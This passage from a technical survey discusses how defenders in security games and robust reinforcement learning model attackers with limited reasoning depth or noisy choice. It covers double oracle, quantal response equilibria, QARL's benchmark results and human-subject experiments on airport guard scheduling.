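The rule in step 2 determines the algorithm. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the level-k recursion, which Lanctot and colleagues call iterated best response. Equal weights give fictitious play, and using an equilibrium of the recorded matrix gives double oracle. In a finite game with exact best responses, double oracle must end. Each round adds a new best response, of which there are finitely many, unless neither side can improve on its mixture, in which case the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. The sensor-placement procedure of Nguyen and colleagues stopped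 at level 17 for a similar reason, since there was no new attack left to add.

In the two-target game, double oracle takes two rounds. The first adds "guard A" and "strike A", and the second adds "strike B". The defender then plays "guard A" 60% of the time and its original random policy 40% of the time, so it guards A exactly 80% of the time. Fictitious play has still not reached exactly 80% after a hundred levels.

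Each round of double oracle needs more simulations than the last, because a round that starts with $n$ policies on each side adds $2n+1$ pairings to the matrix. Best responses trained with neural networks are also only approximate. Lanctot and colleagues therefore propose deep cognitive hierarchies, a parallel version that fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at once. Each level responds to a mixture of the levels below it, as in the model of Camerer and colleagues, but the weights come from the matrix of returns instead of a Poisson distribution. A defender that runs double oracle until it converges has a minimax policy, so it no longer benefits from its adversary's limits.

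### Levels inside a learning step

Recent work also uses levels to stabilise policy gradients. When two players update at the same time, each responds to a policy that the other is about to change. *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has each player first predict the other's update and respond to it, then respond to the predicted response, and so on for $K$ steps.

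A small game shows why this helps. The defender picks a number $x$ and the adversary picks $y$. The defender gains $xy$ and the adversary loses the same amount, so the equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary simultaneous updates move the pair about 0.5% further from equilibrium each time, so after 1,000 updates it is 145 times as far away as it began. If each player instead uses two steps of reasoning and responds to the other's predicted next value, the pair converges. The distance shrinks by about 0.5% per update, and 0.7% of it is left after 1,000 updates.

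The general theorem requires a learning rate below $1/(L(n-1))$, where $n$ is the number of players and $L$ is a smoothness constant of their objectives. With a finite number of steps $K$ and a further condition on how the objectives curve near the solution, the policies approach a local Nash equilibrium, which the paper defines as a point where every player's gradient is zero. This is a weak requirement, because a player's gradient is also zero at its worst policy. The levels here describe how far ahead a learner looks within one update and do not model a limited adversary.

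### Why none of this covers RAD-CHT

Belaire and colleagues point out that each defender level in RAD-CHT faces a problem with optimal substructure once the lower-level attackers are fixed. A single training run could therefore converge in a small enough game, given their assumption that the defender can infer the true state from what it observes. The results about rising levels do not carry over, for several reasons.

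RAD-CHT's mean rises with the level, so its beliefs keep changing, whereas they settle under a fixed mean. In the two-target game, if both sides play for ordinary losses, the defender guards A up to level 5, B at levels 6 and 7, and A again from level 8 to at least level 12, while the adversary changes targets at levels 3, 7 and 12. Each player mostly responds to a window of recent levels, which widens as the level rises. Averaging over this window might damp the cycle in the long run, as averaging over all levels does, but Robinson's proof does not cover weights concentrated on recent levels.

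The theorem also requires one player's gain to be the other's loss. In RAD-CHT, the attacker minimises the defender's return while the defender minimises CCER, and an attack can lower the return without raising CCER. The method might therefore cycle or settle somewhere that is not an equilibrium, even in theory.

### Regret when the opponent's level is known

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *R2-B2*, proved regret bounds for a player that reasons in levels during a repeated game. Both players move at once and neither knows its payoff function. For instance, an attacker alters images and a defender transforms them before classification. Observing each payoff takes substantial resources, so each player fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and an uncertainty for every pair of actions. The player scores a pair as the estimate plus $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ times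 the uncertainty, which favours actions that look good or that it knows little about.

A level-0 player randomises. A level-1 player picks the action with the highest score averaged over the opponent's level-0 probabilities. From level 2 up, the player works out exactly which action an opponent one level lower will choose and picks the action with the highest score against it. After $T$ rounds, with $|A|$ the number of the player's actions, the external regret has these bounds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

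| Player | Opponent | Bound on external regret |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, using an earlier no-regret algorithm | any | order of $\sqrt{T\log\lvert A\rvert}+\sqrt{T\log(2/\delta)}+\sqrt{T\beta_T\gamma_T}$ |
| Level 1 | level 0 | $\sqrt{C_1T\beta_T\gamma_T}$, for expected regret |
| Level $k\ge2$ | level $k-1$ | $\sqrt{C_1T\beta_T\gamma_T}$ |

Here $C_1$ depends on the noise in the payoffs, and $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ observations can give about the payoff function. For a common choice of Gaussian process, $\gamma_T$ grows only as a power of $\log T$, so average regret per round goes to zero.

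Dai and colleagues say that reasoning one level above the opponent brings faster convergence, but the bounds support this only weakly. The two terms that disappear are smaller than the one that stays, since $\beta_T$ already contains $2\log|A|$ and $\gamma_T$ keeps growing, so the bounds have the same order.

The main advantage of the level-$k$ bound is its stronger benchmark. A player who knows the opponent's next action loses at most twice the uncertainty term in that round, compared with the best reply. The bound therefore also holds when the player is compared with a rival who answers every move perfectly. The usual external regret compares the player only with the best fixed action, which may earn nothing in a game like Matching Pennies.

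This depends on being exactly one level above the opponent. The player must also know the level-0 strategy at the bottom of the chain, and from level 2 up it needs the payoffs that the opponent has observed. Dai and colleagues tested the effect of the levels on image classifiers and counted successful attacks over 150 rounds:

| Attacker's level | Defender's level | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
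|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 70.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 12.8 | 113.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 25.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 54.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 70.9 |

On CIFAR-10, moving the defender from level 0 to level 1 cuts a random attacker's successful attacks by almost two thirds. Against a level-2 attacker, however, the level-1 defender does no better than a random defender does against a random attacker. The counts come from one test image per data set, chosen to show the effects clearly, but Dai and colleagues report similar patterns for other images.

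In zero-sum games they also found that a level-1 player suffers less from misjudging its opponent than a level-2 player. The level-1 player prepares for a whole distribution of actions, while the level-2 player responds to one predicted action, which is probably wrong if the player has misjudged the opponent's level. Level 1 also needs the least knowledge. Parsimonious, an existing attack that ignores the defender, had succeeded on 70 undefended images, and a level-1 defender prevented any successful attack on 53 of them.

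### Regret against attackers who change

Security work often assumes that the defender commits first. In a Stackelberg security game, it announces how likely it is to protect each target, and attackers who know these probabilities choose where to strike. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the attackers vary from round to round. Up to $C$ attackers arrive each round, each with one of $K$ known sets of payoffs, and each strikes up to $F$ targets. The defender does not know in advance who is coming. Its regret is how far its payoff falls short of what the best fixed allocation would have achieved, given how the same attackers would have responded to that allocation.

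A defender that chooses the best allocation against the average of past attackers is predictable. Chen and colleagues construct attacker sequences that repeatedly mislead such a defender, so its regret can grow in proportion to $T$. The model-weighing defender in the two-target game had the same weakness.

Their remedy is to add random noise to the counts of past attackers before each optimisation. If the defender learns after every round who attacked, its expected regret is at most $4CF\sqrt{K(F+1)T}$. With three attackers, two types and two strikes each, this bound is about $59\sqrt T$. The defender can lose at most 12 per round relative to the benchmark, and its average regret per round falls below 5% of that maximum after about 9,600 rounds.

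The defender may see only how many strikes each target received. For this case, Chen and colleagues reduce the possible allocations to a finite list of candidates, each with a payoff that is a known linear combination of the payoffs of at most $KF$ basic allocations. One observed total per round is then enough to estimate every candidate's payoff. The regret again grows like $\sqrt T$, provided that the sequence of attackers is fixed before play begins. They also show that no defender can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt T$ in every game of this kind, even with full information.

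The algorithm keeps a weight for every candidate. With two types of attacker, the upper bound on the number of candidates is 12,650 for five targets and about 1.9 trillion for ten. These attackers are limited only in their resources. They know the defender's probabilities and respond to them perfectly.

### Regret against adversaries who remember

In a Markov game the defender also has to learn how the states change and how the adversary reacts to each policy. Nguyen-Tang and Arora work out when this is feasible. With $S$ states, $A$ defender actions, $B$ adversary actions and $H$ steps per episode, policy regret after $T$ episodes behaves as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

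| Adversary | Policy regret |
|---|---|
| Remembers all past policies | at least $T$ |
| Ignores the defender's policies, but may change its own arbitrarily | at least $\sqrt{T(SA)^H}$ |
| Reacts to recent policies by a fixed, arbitrary rule | at least $\min(T, A^{HS})$ |
| Reacts to the current policy by a fixed rule, and similarly to similar policies | at most $H^3S^2AB+\sqrt{H^5SA^2BT}$ |

A small game with five states, two actions per state and ten steps has $2^{50}$ deterministic policies, about a thousand trillion. An adversary with an arbitrary rule can respond to each policy in an unrelated way, so the defender learns nothing about one policy by trying another. If the adversary instead responds similarly to similar policies, the regret bound drops below the largest possible regret after about 58,000 episodes.

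A level-k adversary that has finished training is easier to handle than a population of levels, because the game is then an ordinary MDP. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that if the adversary may switch between $L$ policies in any order, the regret can be as large as $\sqrt{T(SA/L)^L}$, which grows exponentially with $L$ while $L$ is small compared with $SA$. That bound applies to a defender that has to learn the policies as it plays. A defender with a library of trained responses, one for each level, can instead learn which response earns the most reward. If the adversary reacts by a fixed rule to the defender's current policy only, standard algorithms keep policy regret relative to the library at about $H\sqrt{TN}$ for $N$ responses. With the nine responses in the pursuit-evasion study, average regret per episode would fall to 1% of its maximum after about 90,000 episodes.

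Arora extended the theory in 2026 to games in which neither player sees the full state. In each epoch, his algorithm finds all models of the game that fit the data so far, picks the policy with the highest return under the most favourable of them, and keeps that policy for up to twice as many episodes as in the previous epoch. It discards the first $m-1$ episodes, where $m$ is the length of the adversary's memory, to let the adversary adjust to the new policy. The epoch ends early if the data contradict the chosen model. Without this test, the defender could stay with a badly chosen policy for a constant fraction of all episodes.

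The policy regret is of order

$$H\sqrt{\bar\beta_T\,d_E\,T}+mH\log T$$

up to logarithms. Here $d_E$ measures how many different policies the defender may have to try before it can predict the results of the rest, and $\bar\beta_T$ measures how much the data must disagree with a model before the algorithm rejects it. The length of the adversary's memory counts in both terms, because $\bar\beta_T$ also grows with $m$. Arora also proves that no algorithm can beat order $\sqrt{d_E T}$, even if the defender sees everything and the adversary has only one action.

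These guarantees are useful only once $T$ exceeds $\bar\beta_T d_E$, because until then the bound is no smaller than the largest possible regret. By Arora's formula, $d_E$ exceeds 600,000 in a game with five states, ten steps, two actions and five possible observations for each player, and observations that identify the state only in pairs.

Arora's theorem also assumes that observations reveal enough about the hidden state, that the true game is among the models considered, and that the adversary's action probabilities change by at most a constant times the change it sees in the defender's behaviour. An adversary that always plays its exact best response breaks this last condition. In the two-target game, it moves all its strikes from A to B when the chance of guarding A passes 80%, however small the increase. An adversary that chooses with some noise would shift its strikes gradually and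 could meet the condition.

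## Adversaries that choose with noise

A level-k adversary picks the best reply to a mistaken belief about the defender. In models of noisy choice, the adversary knows the defender's policy but does not always pick the best reply to it.

### Quantal response

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, define a quantal response by three properties. The player gives every action some probability, gives better actions more probability than worse ones, and changes these probabilities continuously as the payoffs change. The most common version is the logit rule. With $Q(s,o)$ the defender's expected return after the adversary takes action $o$ in state $s$, a logit adversary chooses

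$$\nu(o|s) = \frac{e^{-Q(s,o)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{-Q(s,b)/\alpha}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the temperature. Suppose one of two attacks lowers the defender's score by one point more than the other. The adversary picks the more harmful attack 73% of the time at temperature 1 and almost always at temperature 0.1. If the gap is three points, it picks the more harmful attack 95% of the time even at temperature 1, so it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten, so a temperature estimated in one game does not carry over to a game with a different reward scale.

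In 1995, McKelvey and Palfrey proposed the quantal response equilibrium (QRE), a pair of policies in which each player makes a quantal response to the other's actual policy. As the temperature falls to zero, the QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium, and as the temperature rises, both players move towards random play.

Limited depth and noise give an adversary different weaknesses. A level-2 adversary may carry out a ten-step attack perfectly but plan it against a defence the defender isn't using. A noisy adversary plans against the actual defence, but if it finds the right move 90% of the time at each step, it completes a ten-step attack only 35% of the time. A defender can exploit the level-2 adversary by acting unexpectedly, and the noisy one by making sure that only long, precise attacks succeed.

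### A noisy attacker in the two-target game

In the game with targets A and B, let the defender guard A with probability $p$, and let a logit attacker know $p$. It strikes A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(5p-4)/\alpha}}$$

At the minimax policy, $p = 0.8$, this attacker splits its strikes evenly at any temperature. If the defender guards A a little more often, B becomes the better target, but the noisy attacker still sometimes strikes A and usually finds it guarded. At temperature 1, the defender does best by guarding A about 93% of the time. The attacker then strikes A 34% of the time, and the average loss falls from 0.80 to about 0.71. The worst-case loss rises to 0.93, however, because an attacker without noise would always strike B.

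Misjudging the temperature does fairly little harm. The policy tuned for temperature 1 beats minimax when the true temperature is above about 0.46, and its loss is never more than 0.13 above minimax. The level-3 defender, by comparison, risked a loss of 4.

This calculation assumes that the defender anticipates how the attacker will react to $p$. In a QRE, each player instead takes the other's policy as given. The table compares the two for a noisy attacker and a defender that makes no mistakes:

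| Attacker's temperature | Best policy if the defender anticipates the reaction: guards A | Average loss | Worst-case loss | Equilibrium policy: guards A | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 94% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.71 | 0.93 | 100% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.62 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.62 | 1.00 |

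At temperature 0.5, the equilibrium defender has a higher worst-case loss but no lower expected loss. This is because the attacker strikes A exactly 20% of the time, and at that rate guarding A and guarding B are equally good. The equilibrium policy does not account for the fact that extra guards at A drive the attacker away from A. For the same reason, external regret is misleading against adversaries that react. To exploit a noisy attacker, a defender should optimise against the attacker's response rule rather than play the equilibrium policy.

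### From entropy to equilibrium

Entropy, $\mathcal H(\nu) = -\sum_o \nu(o)\log\nu(o)$, measures how unpredictable a policy is. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. Entropy regularisation adds it to both players' goals:

$$\max_\mu \min_\nu\; J(\mu,\nu) + \beta\,\mathcal H(\mu) - \alpha\,\mathcal H(\nu)$$

The adversary still wants to lower the defender's return, but it also earns a bonus for unpredictability. The solution to this game is a QRE of the original one. To see why, fix the defender's policy and look at the adversary's choice in one state:

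1. The adversary picks probabilities that minimise $\sum_o \nu(o)Q(s,o) + \alpha\sum_o \nu(o)\log\nu(o)$ and sum to 1.
2. At the minimum, it cannot gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. The quantity $Q(s,o)+\alpha\log\nu(o)$ must therefore be the same for every action.
3. Solving for $\nu(o)$ gives a probability proportional to $e^{-Q(s,o)/\alpha}$, which is the logit rule.

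The same steps with $\beta$ give the defender's policy. An exact best response in the regularised game is therefore a quantal response in the original game, and a Nash equilibrium of the regularised game is a QRE of the original.

In a Markov game, the argument applies state by state, with the entropy of later choices included in $Q$. The adversary therefore steers towards states where it will have many similar options, which an adversary that merely makes mistakes would not do. The entropy term also affects the defender, because the adversary's bonus counts against the defender. In the two-target game at temperature 1, always guarding A raises the average loss from 0.71 to 0.73, but it scores better on the regularised objective because it makes the attacker more predictable.

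Regularisation is popular mainly because it makes games easier to solve. In *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, Cen, Wei and Chi (2021) proved that the regularised game has a unique solution and that their methods approach it at a linear rate, so the error shrinks by a constant fraction with every update. Each player first predicts its own next policy, then updates against the opponent's predicted policy. The number of updates needed grows with the largest payoff divided by the temperature and hardly depends on the number of actions. With a low enough temperature, the methods get within $\epsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium of the original game in a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon$.

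These results require exact evaluation of every policy, and for Markov games the guaranteed convergence can be very slow. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) proves a linear rate for learning rates of at most $(1-\gamma)^3/(32000\,S)$, where $S$ is the number of states. Its error bound shrinks by a fraction $(1-\gamma)\eta\alpha/4$ per update, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\alpha$ is the temperature. With five states, a discount of 0.99 and a temperature of 1, the bound takes about 64 trillion updates to fall by a factor of 2.7. Larger learning rates may work in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

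### Instability in simple control problems

RARL, the alternating method, has no such guarantee. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) tests it on linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the state and the actions, and costs are quadratic. Engineers have solved such problems exactly for decades, but even here, letting each agent greedily improve against the other in turn can easily destabilise the system, so that the state grows without limit.

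A one-dimensional example shows one way this can happen. A deviation $x$ becomes $x+u+w$ at the next step, where $u$ is the defender's correction and $w$ is the adversary's push. The defender minimizes a loss of $x^2+u^2$ per step, and the adversary maximizes that loss minus a penalty of $2.5w^2$ for pushing. Without an adversary, the best controller corrects 62% of the deviation at each step. Against this controller, a constant push $w$ holds the deviation at $1.62w$ and gives the defender a loss of $3.62w^2$ per step. This exceeds the adversary's penalty, and the adversary's net gain grows as it pushes harder. Its best response is therefore an unlimited push, and alternating training breaks down on the adversary's first turn.

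The game has an equilibrium in which the defender corrects 88% of the deviation. The same constant push then adds $2.28w^2$ per step to the defender's loss, which is less than the adversary's penalty for pushing. Training from the ordinary controller fails because the adversary responds fully before the defender has learned anything about it. Zhang, Hu and Başar proposed other update schemes for the linear-quadratic case and studied their convergence.

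Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, describe a similar imbalance in systems that are hard to stabilise. In these systems, a strong adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller, and an overly strong adversary can bias the defender's training data and even leave the defender less robust. They therefore constrain the adversary. Another option is to make it noisy at first.

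### Quantal Adversarial RL

Reddi and colleagues used this approach in Quantal Adversarial RL (QARL), posted in 2023. The adversary pushes on a simulated robot, as in RARL. Both players learn with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that already rewards a policy's entropy. SAC's policies approximate the logit rule for continuous actions, where the rule's sum over actions becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly.

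The adversary's network receives the temperature as an input, so one network can represent adversaries with many amounts of noise. QARL keeps a probability distribution over temperatures and repeats four steps:

1. Draw several temperatures from the distribution.
2. Play episodes at each temperature and train the adversary on them, with the defender fixed.
3. Play new episodes and train the defender, with the adversary fixed. The defender's network also receives the adversary's temperature.
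4. Move the distribution towards a target concentrated near zero, as far as two constraints allow.

With $p_\omega$ the new distribution, $p_{\omega'}$ the old one and $p^*$ the target, the update solves

$$\min_\omega D(p_\omega\,\|\,p^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{\alpha\sim p_\omega}[J(\mu,\nu_\alpha)]\ge\xi, \qquad D(p_\omega\,\|\,p_{\omega'})\le\epsilon$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first constraint lets the temperature fall only while the defender's average return stays above a threshold $\xi$. In a test on a hopping robot, the temperature fell when the return was above the threshold, and it rose or held steady when the return was below. The second constraint prevents sudden jumps. If $\epsilon$ is too small, the adversary is still noisy at the end of training, and if it is too large, the adversary's behaviour changes faster than the defender can adapt.

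The thresholds are low. For the hopping robot, $\xi$ is 5, and Reddi and colleagues regard any lower return as a catastrophic failure. The constraint therefore guards against collapse but does not require the defender to perform well before the adversary improves.

Reddi and colleagues describe the first adversary as completely irrational, but their published settings start at an average temperature of 0.05 and end at 0.001. At 0.05, an adversary with accurate value estimates would be 100 times as likely to choose one attack as another if the first lowered the discounted return by 0.23 more. Returns on several of these tasks run into the hundreds, so a temperature of 0.05 adds little noise. Some of the early randomness may come from the network being untrained.

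QARL uses bounded rationality to aid training, without assuming that the real attacker will make mistakes. In the two-target game, a noiseless defender would first learn to guard A all the time. Once the temperature dropped below 0.72, it would guard A less and less, reaching the minimax 80% at temperature zero. Reddi and colleagues compare the procedure to homotopy methods, which solve a hard problem by following the solutions of easier ones. The finished defender does not take advantage of a noisy attacker as the 93% policy does, but it needs no estimate of the attacker's temperature.

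### Scores on 15 control problems

Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with four other adversarial methods on 15 tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, with ten random seeds each. MixedNE-LD adds noise to the learning updates so that they can escape poor solutions. CAT (Curriculum Adversarial Training) raises the adversary's strength on a fixed schedule. In Force Curriculum, which Reddi and colleagues built for the comparison, QARL's automatic update controls the adversary's maximum force and not its temperature. The table gives the average change relative to SAC trained without any adversary:

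| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| QARL | +4.2 ± 0.5% | +48.7 ± 1.2% |
| RARL | −5.7 ± 0.3% | +10.1 ± 0.6% |
| Force Curriculum | −14.7 ± 0.3% | −3.3 ± 0.6% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6 ± 0.2% | +20.0 ± 1.1% |
| CAT | −18.0 ± 0.2% | +11.7 ± 0.8% |

To measure performance, they froze the finished defender, trained a new adversary against it and recorded the defender's return against that adversary. To measure robustness, they removed the adversary and changed the physics, such as the robot's mass or the floor's friction. It is somewhat unclear whether the scores in the performance column were measured under attack, because they ran tests with and without an attack and attribute the other methods' losses to poor "nominal" performance, a term that usually means results without an attack.

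If the column does refer to the new adversary, the gain is small for a method designed to withstand one. Plain SAC, trained without an adversary, did only about 4% worse than QARL and better than all the other adversarial methods. QARL's large advantage is under changed physics. Averages of percentages can also mislead, since a task on which SAC scores close to zero can produce a very large relative gain.

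Force Curriculum is the most informative comparison because it differs from QARL mainly in adjusting the adversary's strength instead of its precision. Its poor scores suggest that a strong but imprecise adversary works better early in training than a weak but precise one. In a separate test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. RARL settled on a poor policy, while the QARL robot learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others. It withstood winds up to four times as strong as in training, and Force Curriculum sometimes did too.

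### Later tests of QARL

In *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo gave the adversary control of a moving obstacle in the path of a simulated four-legged robot. One network steers the robot and another, trained beforehand, moves its legs. QARL's schedule sets the adversary's temperature. They tested the trained robot in a room with a trained adversarial obstacle and two static obstacles in random places.

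The robustness scores were 0.39 for their method, 0.13 for RARL and 0 for robots trained with static or randomly moving obstacles. The published table attaches percent signs to these numbers, which would mean that every method almost always failed. If the scores are instead fractions, robots trained with their method succeeded 39% of the time and those trained with RARL 13%. The ranking is the same either way. They note that their method can so far handle only one obstacle in front of the robot at a time.

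A less favourable test comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, who reran QARL and RARL on four of the tasks with five seeds, starting from QARL's published code. They also trained a new adversary against each frozen defender. The returns were:

| Method | Cartpole, sparse reward | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 107 ± 183 | 258 ± 50 | 14 ± 16 | 268 ± 52 |
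| QARL | 111 ± 189 | 254 ± 47 | 9 ± 8 | 293 ± 42 |
| UACER | 335 ± 7 | 342 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | 313 ± 30 |

QARL and RARL each scored higher on two tasks, and all the differences are well within the spread. Wu and colleagues also measured stability, by averaging how much a defender's score dropped from one evaluation to the next during training. QARL's drops were smaller than RARL's on the cartpole task and slightly larger on the other three. The test covers only four tasks and leaves out SAC, so it can't overturn the earlier averages, but it suggests that the temperature schedule's advantage varies a lot between tasks.

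UACER is QARL with five value estimators for each player in place of SAC's usual two. It adds a multiple of the estimators' disagreement to their average, which favours actions with uncertain values, and shrinks the multiple from 1 to about 0.2 during training. The same change improved RARL, so much of the gain does not depend on the adversary's rationality. Neither RARL nor QARL is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, although Wu and colleagues state that UACER inherits such a guarantee from them. Reddi and colleagues proved only that the regularised game's solution is a QRE, not that training with neural networks will find it.

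### Noise combined with risk aversion

Noise alone simplifies the problem less in games that are not zero-sum, such as the power-grid game. For example, if two players each earn 1 when they choose the same of two options and 0 otherwise, the game has three logit equilibria below a temperature of 0.5: both players favour the first option, both favour the second, or both choose each option with equal probability. Computing a Nash equilibrium in general games is also intractable.

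*Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) adds risk aversion to noisy choice and calls the result a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. A common version of the risk-averse loss is

$$\frac1\kappa\log\sum_o \nu(o)\,e^{\kappa\,\ell(\mu,o)}$$

where $\ell(\mu,o)$ is the average loss of policy $\mu$ if the opponent takes action $o$. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average loss, and for very large $\kappa$ only the worst action counts. In the two-target game, suppose the defender expects 10% of strikes to come at A. An ordinary defender guards B and loses 0.4 on average, but 4 whenever the strike does come at A. With $\kappa=1$, the defender guards A 64% of the time. Its average loss rises to 0.72, while its loss from a strike at A falls to 1.45.

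A defender that solves the entropy-regularised game against an attacker with temperature $\alpha$ chooses the same policy as a risk-averse defender with $\kappa=1/\alpha$ that expects random strikes. A less noisy attacker in the first problem therefore corresponds to a more risk-averse defender in the second.

If players are noisy and risk-averse enough, one can compute this equilibrium efficiently for any payoffs, in matrix games and in Markov games with a fixed number of steps. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) extends the result to discounted games without a fixed end and proves that a form of Q-learning converges to the equilibrium. The proof requires the discount factor to be below a limit that depends on the players' noise and risk aversion, which may exclude long-horizon tasks.

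In March 2026, Gonzales and colleagues addressed large state spaces by assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features of the state and actions. Their algorithm, RQRE-OVI, works backwards from the last of $H$ steps. At each step it estimates the value of every combination of actions, adds a bonus where data are scarce, and computes the risk-averse equilibrium of the resulting one-step game.

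Their regret measure adds up, over $K$ episodes, the most that any player could have gained by switching to its own best noisy, risk-averse reply. With high probability it is at most of order

$$L\,B\sqrt{K d^3H^3} \;+\; KH\,(\text{approximation errors})$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible value, which grows with the noise because the objective includes an entropy bonus. $L$ measures how sensitive the players' assessment of environmental risk is to errors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if $L$ is 1, the bound is informative only after about $d^3H^3$ episodes, which is a million for ten features and ten steps. The second term grows with every episode, so the average regret goes to zero only if the errors in estimating risk and computing equilibria also go to zero.

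They also prove that a small error in the estimated payoffs changes the equilibrium policy by at most a proportional amount. A Nash equilibrium can change abruptly. For example, in a coordination game where agreeing on one option pays 1 and agreeing on the other pays slightly less, a tiny error can reverse which option pays more, and a rule that always selects the better-paying equilibrium then switches both players to the other option. The bound on the policy change is tighter for players with more noise or more risk aversion, but these players give up some expected return.

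The experiments used two cooperative games. In a grid version of Stag Hunt, the players earn 4 each if both choose stag and 2 each if both choose hare. A player who chooses stag alone gets nothing. Less risk-averse players learned to choose stag and reached team returns near 60. The most risk-averse players learned to choose hare and reached returns near 20, but lost little when their partner began to act erratically.

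In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup in a cramped kitchen, the partner ignored its policy 30% of the time and repeated a fixed action. Moderately risk-averse players kept 60 to 80% of their return, while less risk-averse players, noisy players without risk aversion and Nash players kept under 40%. When players trained by different methods were paired for the first time, noisy players without risk aversion did about as well as Nash players. Gonzales and colleagues conclude that risk aversion, rather than bounded rationality, produced the robustness. They did not test the method against an opponent trying to do harm.

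## How deeply real attackers reason

A defender that exploits limited depth or noisy choice in its adversary model gains only if real attackers behave that way. Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments in which paid volunteers played the attacker. Newer studies use a learning program as the attacker or measure how far ahead a language model reasons.

### Three guards and eight gates

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) used a web game modelled on Los Angeles International Airport, with its eight terminals as possible targets. In each round a participant, playing the attacker, opens one of eight gates, three of which are guarded. The screen shows the probability that each gate is guarded, the points for opening it unguarded and the penalty for getting caught. The defender commits to these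 probabilities before the attacker chooses.

Level-k reasoning does not apply in this game because a player's level determines what he believes the other side will do, and these attackers can read that on the screen. Yang and colleagues therefore modelled noisy choice, applying the logit rule to each gate's expected points. They express the noise as a precision $\lambda$, one divided by the temperature, and estimated it at 0.55 from their own participants and 0.76 from an earlier experiment's data. At 0.55, a gate worth one more expected point attracts 1.7 times as many attackers.

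They then computed the guard schedule that earns the defender the most against such an attacker, and compared it with three others:

- The maximin schedule assumes that the attacker always opens the gate that hurts the defender most.
- DOBSS, the algorithm behind the airport's own scheduling system, assumes that the attacker always opens the gate with the most expected points.
- COBRA prepares for any choice whose expected points are within a fixed margin of the best.

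Yang and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 50 cents plus one cent per point. At least 80 people played each combination of payoffs and schedule. The schedule based on noisy choice significantly outperformed maximin in all seven payoff settings, DOBSS in six and COBRA in five. About two thirds of participants did not pick the gate with the most expected points.

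COBRA went wrong by leaving one gate unguarded because another was worth more to attackers on average, at 3.2 points. The unguarded gate gave attackers a certain 1 point, while the other carried a 53% risk of losing a point. Roughly 10% of participants took the certain point, and the defender lost 6 points each time. Applied to the published payoffs, the logit rule predicts that 9 to 11% of attackers would choose the unguarded gate.

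Maximin had the smallest spread of results across individual attackers and generally the best worst case. However, it was at a disadvantage in this test because it ignores the attackers' payoffs. The game was not zero-sum, so the gate where an attack hurt the defender most was often not the one attackers preferred. Part of the gain over maximin therefore comes from using the attackers' payoffs. DOBSS also uses them, so the comparison with DOBSS is better evidence that allowing for attackers' mistakes helps.

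The participants learned their results only at the end, so they could not adapt. Poachers, by contrast, can respond each time they see rangers change their patrols. Real attackers also rarely see exact probabilities and payoffs.

### A schedule that needs no model of the attacker

A year earlier, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, had questioned whether the defender needs to model the attacker's noise at all. Their algorithm, MATCH, takes the attacker's best gate $q$ as the expected choice and limits the damage from any other choice $j$:

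$$U^d_q - U^d_j \;\le\; \beta\,\bigl(U^a_q - U^a_j\bigr)$$

Here $U^d$ and $U^a$ are the defender's and the attacker's expected points. With $\beta=1$, if the attacker loses half a point by making a mistake, the defender loses at most half a point. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives the same worst-case guarantee as maximin, while a very large $\beta$ gives the schedule for a perfectly rational attacker.

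Pita and colleagues had 363 people play 8,823 games across 104 payoff settings. Although they had not tuned $\beta$, MATCH did as well as or better than the noise-based schedule in over 90% of the settings.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, responded by replacing expected points in the logit rule with a weighted sum of three of the five numbers that participants saw for each gate. These are the guard probability $x$, the attacker's reward $R$ and the attacker's penalty $P$, which is negative. A version that added the other two numbers, the defender's reward and penalty, predicted choices no better.

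$$\hat U = -9.85\,x + 0.37\,R + 0.15\,P$$

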